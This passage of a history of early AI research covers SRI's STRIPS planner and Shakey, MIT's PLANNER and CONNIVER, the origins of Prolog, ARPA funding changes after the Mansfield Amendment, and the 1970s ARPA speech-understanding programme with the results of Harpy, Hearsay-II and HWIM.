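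In *STRIPS*, Fikes and Nilsson (1971) tested the finished program on three tasks. Planning took 66 seconds of computing time for pushing three boxes together, 113 for turning on a light and 123 for reaching a place in another room. Theorem proving still used between 73 and 85 per cent of the time, despite the new design. The plan for the light had the robot needlessly climb onto a box and off again before pushing it to the switch, climbing back on and turning on the light. Shakey could neither climb nor work a switch, so it never carried out this plan. The program had no action for pushing a box through a doorway in these tests, though SRI added one later.

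The designers of STRIPS also compared it with Green's program. On a version of the three-box task that needed four actions, STRIPS found a plan and Green's program did not, although it had solved an easier version that needed two. This is the best direct evidence that separating the searches helped, but it comes from only one task, and STRIPS's own designers ran the comparison.

The convention about unchanged facts had gaps. If a second box sat on top of the first, the program could deduce that the second box was in A. When the robot pushed the first box into B, this deduction became false, but the program removed only the first box's old position from its records. STRIPS therefore had to record which basic facts each deduction depended on. In 1993, Fikes and Nilsson called their old solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed", and said a satisfactory formal account had taken many years.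 The planner also assumed that nothing happened except the robot's actions.

The real robot also ran a program that checked the plan after every action. The program first tested whether the goal was already met, then whether the plan's final action could be carried out, then the one before it, and so on back through the plan. If somebody had carried the box into B, the robot would stop. If the robot had failed to reach A, it would try again. It made a new plan only when no part of the old one could be used.

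### MIT's answer

Carl Hewitt, a student at MIT, started from a different view of knowledge. In his programming language PLANNER, knowledge took the form of procedures, each labelled with the kind of goal it could achieve. For the box task, a programmer might write two:

- To get the box into room y, find out which room x it is in, get the robot into x, and push the box from x to y.
- To get the robot into room y, find out which room x it is in, and go from x to y.

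The goal is "box in B". PLANNER checks its stored facts, finds that the box is elsewhere, and runs the first procedure because its label matches the goal. The procedure looks up the box's position, A, and sets a new goal, "robot in A". This goal matches the label of the second procedure, which moves the robot from B to A. The first procedure then resumes and pushes the box into B. Each action erases old facts and records new ones, so PLANNER, like STRIPS, needs no statements about what stays the same.

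STRIPS works out that the robot has to go to A before it can push, whereas in PLANNER the programmer writes that order into a procedure beforehand. If a procedure fails, PLANNER automatically returns to its most recent choice and tries another option, a method called backtracking.

PLANNER was central to MIT's plans. Minsky and Papert's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (1970) covers it straight after the introduction, before their vision project. By then Hewitt's colleagues had a working subset of the language, which Terry Winograd used in a program that discussed and moved blocks in a simulated world.

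Hewitt and his colleagues objected that a general proof procedure treats all statements alike. The rule for pushing is useful when the robot has to move a box, but a resolution program may also try it where any person would see that it was irrelevant. The number of useless combinations grows with the collection of facts. They thought a programmer who knows when a fact is useful should be able to tell the machine.

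The objection was right about QA3, and SRI's researchers had reached much the same conclusion. Nilsson and Fikes wrote in 1970 that Green's single search led to "gross inefficiency" and made it much harder to use knowledge about the subject. But Green had never relied on logic alone. QA3 could call ordinary FORTRAN routines to find a path across the floor, and he suggested writing fast special programs for common problems and keeping the logical statements for cases where those programs failed.

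Some people, whom Fikes and Nilsson did not name, had asked why a machine should assemble plans that a programmer could easily write in advance. SRI's researchers replied, reasonably, that any stock of ready-made procedures is finite. A robot will sooner or later meet a task that its procedures don't quite cover, and must then combine them in a new way. The researchers conceded that the search would fail if the task was too far beyond those procedures.

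A logical statement can also serve more than one purpose. A program can use the rule for pushing to plan a push, or to predict where the box will be if somebody else orders one. A PLANNER programmer would normally write a second procedure for the prediction. The rule is also easier to check, because whether it is true does not depend on when a program will use it.

### Criticism from inside MIT

PLANNER soon had critics at MIT too, including Gerald Sussman, who had helped write its working subset. In *Why Conniving is Better than Planning* (February 1972), he argued that a high-level language gets its power from the structure it imposes on its users' problem solving, so a good one should discourage bad algorithms. In an April 1972 version of the paper, Sussman and Drew McDermott complained that PLANNER's automatic backtracking encouraged inefficient programs and hid what was happening from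 the user. They also thought PLANNER's commands had impressive names but only superficial power.

Suppose the box task has two doorways between the rooms, and the program chooses a doorway first and then one of four sides of the box to push from. If the box is too wide for the chosen doorway, PLANNER goes back to its latest choice, the side, and tries the other three before it reconsiders the doorway, because its automatic backtracking doesn't identify which choice caused the failure. Sussman and McDermott offered a new language, CONNIVER, which let the programmer decide which choice to revisit.

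Their criticism weakened MIT's case against logic. PLANNER was supposed to replace blind search with knowledge of what to do next, but it still searched blindly whenever a procedure offered a choice. CONNIVER gave programmers more control but made them do more of the work.

Meanwhile, SRI was borrowing from PLANNER. Johns Rulifson, Jan Derksen and Richard Waldinger had begun QA4 as a successor to QA3, with a more powerful logic. By October 1970, according to Raphael, it had turned into a programming language for writing theorem provers and problem solvers. Like PLANNER, it let a goal call any procedure whose pattern matched, and it could backtrack automatically. Raphael expected the group would probably write future versions of both STRIPS and QA3 in it. *Research in Advanced Formal Theorem-Proving Techniques* (Raphael, Fikes and Waldinger, 1973) summed up three years of this work. Despite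 its title, the report was about computer languages for expressing problem-solving procedures.

Researchers in Europe brought the two positions closer still. Robert Kowalski in Edinburgh showed that a program could treat a logical rule of the form "A is true if B and C are true" as a procedure that establishes A by first establishing B, then C. Alain Colmerauer's group in Marseille built the language Prolog along these lines in 1972. Prolog programs were statements of logic, as the SRI group would have wanted, and they ran much as PLANNER's procedures did, with the automatic backtracking that Sussman and McDermott had just criticized.

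## Tighter money and the speech programme, 1969 to 1980

While SRI and MIT were arguing about logic and procedures, ARPA was changing the terms on which it funded both. Newell traced the change to the Vietnam War. He told Norberg that the Johnson administration had paid for six months or a year of the fighting without going to Congress, and that officials searched everywhere for unspent money. Carnegie was one of the places they looked, because ARPA had been committing its funds three years ahead. ARPA told the department to live on what it had and to submit no proposals for two or three years, and Newell said that as a result the department forgot how to write them.

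When the reserve ran out, Carnegie had to apply one year at a time, and sometimes it didn't learn whether it would get the money until a month or two into the year. Lawrence Roberts, who ran IPTO, told Newell that Carnegie had grown big enough for people to ask questions about it, so he had to hold its funding at $1.5 million a year. Newell thought this happened in the 1960s. Norberg put it at about 1972 and said the $1.5 million was a cut from $1.8 million.

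### What Congress wrote

Histories of AI often give more weight to the Mansfield Amendment, named after Senator Mike Mansfield. It is Section 203 of *Public Law 91-121*, which became law on 19 November 1969. The section barred the armed forces from spending money authorised by that Act on any research project or study without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

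That test was strict, but the act authorised money only for the fiscal year that ended on 30 June 1970. The next year's law, the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 91-441* (1970), covered Defense Department money from "this or any other Act". A project now needed only to have, in the judgement of the Secretary of Defense, "a potential relationship to a military function or operation". Licklider's old argument that command and control would come to depend on AI could have met that test. In the same law, Congress urged the government to spend more on basic research and to route a larger share of that money through the civilian National Science Foundation. The historian Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, dates the requirement for military relevance to 1973, but the strictest version had lapsed by then.

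The amendment probably mattered more as a warning to officials than as a rule. According to the National Research Council, Roberts and his successors had to justify AI by its immediate military usefulness. Roberts had also given AI a formal programme and its own budget line, which made it easier for outsiders to find and question. ARPA started asking for interim reports and more tangible results. Yet the council found that the money reaching Carnegie, MIT and Stanford did not "diminish much".

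### Four centres under pressure

In June 1969, five months before the amendment, McCarthy and colleagues at Stanford asked ARPA for $1,975,859 to cover eighteen months from January 1970. Salaries made up 43 per cent of the total, and the university charged another 57 cents in overheads for every dollar of salary. Dendral, the chemistry program, accounted for about $302,000, more than a third of it for time on an IBM computer at $500 an hour. The rest of the laboratory had its own machines, but its six display consoles were in use about 18 hours a day, and the laboratory asked for $80,000 to buy six more.

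Stanford requested $1.36 million for the last twelve months, nearly as much as Roberts later allowed Carnegie for a whole computer science department. The proposal's summary named no military use for any of its main research objectives, which ranged from representation theory to models of cognitive processes. The proposal is evidence of what Stanford felt able to ask for in 1969, though ARPA may have granted less.

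At MIT, Minsky's group left Project MAC in 1970 and became the MIT AI Lab. Independence gave the researchers control of their own budget, but AI was no longer part of a larger project whose main product, time-sharing, was easy to explain. According to the journalist Steven Levy, cited in Communications of the ACM, the laboratory's programmers worked behind locked doors and barricades because of antiwar protesters. Minsky defended taking Defense Department money, which he thought did less intellectual damage than money from the Commerce or Education departments would have.

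SRI was the most exposed to cuts because it depended on contracts and had no university budget. ARPA's support for Shakey ended in 1972. The National Research Council connects SRI's losses with a report on AI that the mathematician James Lighthill wrote in 1973 for Britain's science funding council. Lighthill was especially harsh about robotics, and the Defense Department then set up an American panel that raised some of the same doubts. The report came too late to have ended support for Shakey, but it may help explain why ARPA was unwilling to pay for another robot. Even that is uncertain, since Saul Amarel, an AI researcher who later ran IPTO, said the report had no effect in the United States.

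Carnegie tried to carry on as before. It began building C.mmp, a computer made of many small processors, with ARPA money it already had. ARPA objected that nobody had given permission. Newell and his colleagues replied that the money was theirs and they had not asked for any more. But by about 1972 Newell was bargaining like everyone else. Steve Crocker, a programme manager at IPTO, had $200,000 for research on symbolic descriptions of computers, and Newell asked his colleague William Wulf whether they could recast some of Wulf's work to fit. He found this "a little dicey", but it started a line of research that lasted for years.

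### The speech programme

The largest piece of new funding, for speech research, came with conditions that AI researchers had not faced before. At one of IPTO's meetings of principal investigators, veterans of the field from MIT and Lincoln Laboratory persuaded Roberts to revive it. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Laboratories had published a letter ridiculing people who thought a machine could recognise ordinary speech, and Newell believed that the letter had stopped such research at Bell and nearly everywhere else. A National Academy of Sciences committee under Pierce also advised Roberts against the programme.

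Roberts asked Newell, who had never worked on speech, to chair a study committee. He explained that the programme was too big to start unless somebody told him it was a good idea. "I was a device for Larry", Newell said later. The committee could hardly have been neutral, but it made the plan more realistic. Roberts had wanted a machine that understood 10,000 words spoken by anyone. In 1971 the committee proposed 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people on a restricted subject.

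The speech would still be continuous, which was the hard part. People do not pause between words, so a program has to work out where each word ends while identifying the word. The committee wanted the machine to misunderstand fewer than 10 per cent of sentences. The committee allowed a few seconds of computing for each second of speech, on a future computer running 100 million instructions a second.

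According to the National Research Council, Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to fund five more. The main contracts went to Carnegie, SRI, Lincoln Laboratory, the System Development Corporation (SDC) and BBN. A steering committee oversaw the projects, led first by Licklider and then by Newell when Licklider returned to run IPTO. Its members were the heads of the competing projects and a few outsiders, called public members. The committee visited every site, made the groups share their work and, halfway through, chose which of the complete systems should continue. Only the public members cast the final votes. "We killed our friends", Newell told Norberg. ARPA's managers, who controlled the money, carried out the decision by not renewing contracts. By the end, only Carnegie, BBN and a joint effort by SRI and SDC were still building complete systems.

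Newell counted as a public member although he worked at Carnegie with Raj Reddy, who led one of the competing projects. Newell admitted to "a little inconsistency there".

He thought the cooperation worked because almost nobody except Reddy had any other way to do speech research. ARPA tried to copy the arrangement for automatic programming, in which a computer writes programs from a description of what they should do, but the attempt failed. Newell thought this was because those researchers already had projects of their own and treated the new programme as another way to pay for them. Even the speech researchers cooperated only until their programme ended, and then complained bitterly about having had to.

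### Two ways to understand a sentence

Carnegie entered two systems, both of which answered spoken questions about a collection of AI papers, such as "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?"

Hearsay-II used separate programs for sounds, syllables, words, grammar and so on, which communicated through a shared store called a blackboard. If the word program found a good match for "Feldman" near the end of the recording, it posted that guess with a score. The grammar program could then predict that "and" might come just before it, and another program would check whether the sound there fitted. The system could therefore start from the words it matched best and work outwards in both directions.

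Harpy did most of its work before anyone spoke. It combined the permitted sentences and the pronunciations of all their words into one large network, in which every path from start to finish was a complete sentence spelled out in sounds. When somebody asked a question, Harpy moved through the network from left to right:

1. It compared the next short stretch of sound with the sounds that could come next on each path it was following.
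2. It updated every path's score.
3. It kept the paths whose scores were close to the best and dropped the others.

At the end, Harpy chose the sentence on the best surviving path. Dropping paths was a heuristic of the kind Newell and Simon had used since the Logic Theorist. It saved a lot of computing, but Harpy could not recover the right path if it scored badly early on. The network came from Dragon, an earlier Carnegie program by James Baker that relied on probabilities and contained very little that the department would have recognised as AI.

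### The results

Dennis Klatt, an MIT speech scientist who had taken part in the programme, published the results of the 1976 tests in 1977. The third column below shows roughly how many words the system's grammar allowed at each point in a sentence, with a higher number meaning a harder task.

| System | Speakers | Possible next words | Test sentences | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy (Carnegie) | 5 | 33 | 184 | 95% |
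| Hearsay-II (Carnegie) | 1 | 33 | 22 | 91% |
| HWIM (BBN) | 3 | 196 | 124 | 44% |
| SDC | 1 | 105 | 54 | 24% |

Newell told Norberg that only Harpy and Hearsay-II had met the targets. He was right about Harpy. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words, and its speakers included men and women. It took about 80 seconds to process each second of speech on Carnegie's PDP-10, which ran only about 0.35 million instructions a second. Harpy therefore needed about 28 million instructions for each second of speech, and the computer the committee had imagined could easily have run it in real time.

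The case that Hearsay-II met the targets is much weaker. It misunderstood two sentences out of 22, and a third mistake would have taken it over the 10 per cent limit. The test also used only one speaker, although the targets called for several. With a looser grammar, Hearsay-II understood only about three-quarters of the sentences. The National Research Council says only that Harpy came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them. It names Carnegie's other entry as Hearsay-I, the earlier version.

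BBN had some reason to feel aggrieved. Its system, HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), had to choose among about six times as many words at each point as Carnegie's did. The targets had called for a restricted subject without saying how restricted, and the organisers had not settled the details of the tests at the start. A group could therefore improve its score by choosing an easier grammar. SRI's work never got a proper trial, because the joint system was not ready and SDC tested a simpler one of its own.

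### Heilmeier and the missing second programme

George Heilmeier, an engineer who had managed research at RCA, became ARPA's director in 1975. He wanted every proposal to explain in plain language what the researchers were trying to do, how people already did it and what was new about their approach. Proposals also had to say who would care if the work succeeded, how much it would cost and which tests would show progress along the way. Carnegie had got its first $300,000 for a letter that answered almost none of these questions.

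The pressure had been building before he arrived. In about 1974, Licklider, then in his second term at IPTO, answered Newell's outline of a proposal with 27 typed pages on what to drop and what to add so that ARPA would approve it. Norberg had seen this reply, but Newell didn't remember it. Newell did remember exchanging messages with Licklider late at night, several nights a week, and by his 1976 sabbatical he was "black angry" at having spent six or seven years on such work instead of science.

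Newell recalled Heilmeier summoning the researchers to Washington and lecturing them for several hours on how things were going to be. Nobody argued. "He totally cowed the community", Newell said. Other people had told Norberg that they stood up to Heilmeier at a hotel near Dulles Airport. These may have been two different meetings, though Newell did not remember a second. He mostly remembered the first for his own side's behaviour, which had amazed him.

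The steering committee proposed five more years of speech research, and Newell gave two explanations for why they never happened. In the first, Heilmeier had opposed the programme from the start and killed it. In the second, Heilmeier wanted to save a software research programme and took perhaps half or three-quarters of the speech money to pay for it. A congressional staff member then killed the software programme, and too little was left of the speech programme to defend. Newell thought he had heard this second version from Heilmeier himself, but admitted his memory was dim.

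The first version conflicts with the dates, since the programme was already four years old when Heilmeier took over ARPA. He told Norberg that he had no responsibility for the agency in his previous Pentagon job. Heilmeier later promoted speech research at Texas Instruments, which left Newell without "the foggiest notion" of what Heilmeier really believed.

Licklider, quoted by the National Research Council, thought the programme had met its main objectives but had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". Harpy, for example, took minutes and about $5 of computing to answer one question about a library of AI papers. The dispute over testing also allowed some of ARPA's own managers to conclude that the programme had failed. Many speech scientists outside the programme were glad to agree, because they thought ARPA had funded showy systems and neglected the study of speech. Newell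 said that ARPA had arrived with ten times the couple of million dollars a year these scientists had been living on, but the programme's $3 million a year was far less than that.

BBN stopped speech research when the money ended. At Carnegie, where people still shared funds and equipment freely, Reddy kept a smaller effort going with money from other sources. ARPA returned to the subject on a large scale in 1984, and this time its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance. Baker and his wife Janet, who had also worked on speech at Carnegie, had meanwhile founded a company, Dragon Systems, which in 1997 began selling a program that took dictation in continuous speech.

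### How deep were the cuts?

In Communications of the ACM, Haigh disputes popular accounts that describe the years from 1974 to 1980 as the first "AI winter", when money and confidence collapsed. He points out that the AI section of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by the middle of 1978, much faster than the society as a whole. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977.

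These numbers are good evidence that interest in AI was spreading, but joining a society costs little, and a student who joined did not necessarily have a research grant. Haigh himself accepts that any slowdown hit the few laboratories with large ARPA contracts hardest, and that their members gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs. The four centres still dominated the conference in 1977.

Carnegie's budget is the best available evidence of how much money the centres lost, and it doesn't suggest a collapse. Norberg had a list of the department's funding from 1977 to 1979, which totalled more than $8 million, including $6 million from IPTO. The total surprised Newell, because the speech money had gone by then. If the list covers three years, IPTO was paying $2 million a year, a third more than Roberts's limit, but American prices had risen by more than half since 1972, so the money bought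 less than before. If it covers only two years, Carnegie was better off even after inflation.

Heilmeier may even have protected the field. He told Norberg that he never mentioned information processing to Congress because Congress would have cut it. He was defending his own record, but Norberg had already noticed that Heilmeier's testimony left the subject out. Newell, who had little reason to be generous, also acknowledged that relations between ARPA and Congress were bad in those years regardless of who was director. Still, the people who remembered a winter had reason to, because researchers lost much of their freedom to decide how to use the money and a good deal of their time, and SRI's robot builders lost more than that.

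All four centres outlived the decade, though not always in the same form. Stanford's laboratory became part of the computer science department in 1980, and the university revived it in 2004. The MIT AI Lab, which had split from Project MAC in 1970, merged in 2003 with Project MAC's successor, the Laboratory for Computer Science. Carnegie, which had never had an AI laboratory, opened a Robotics Institute under Reddy in 1979 and turned its department into a School of Computer Science in 1988. SRI had separated from Stanford University in 1970 and still depended on contracts. One of them, an ARPA project on software assistants, led to Siri, which Apple bought in 2010. In 2026 all four institutions still do AI research, but companies build the most capable systems.
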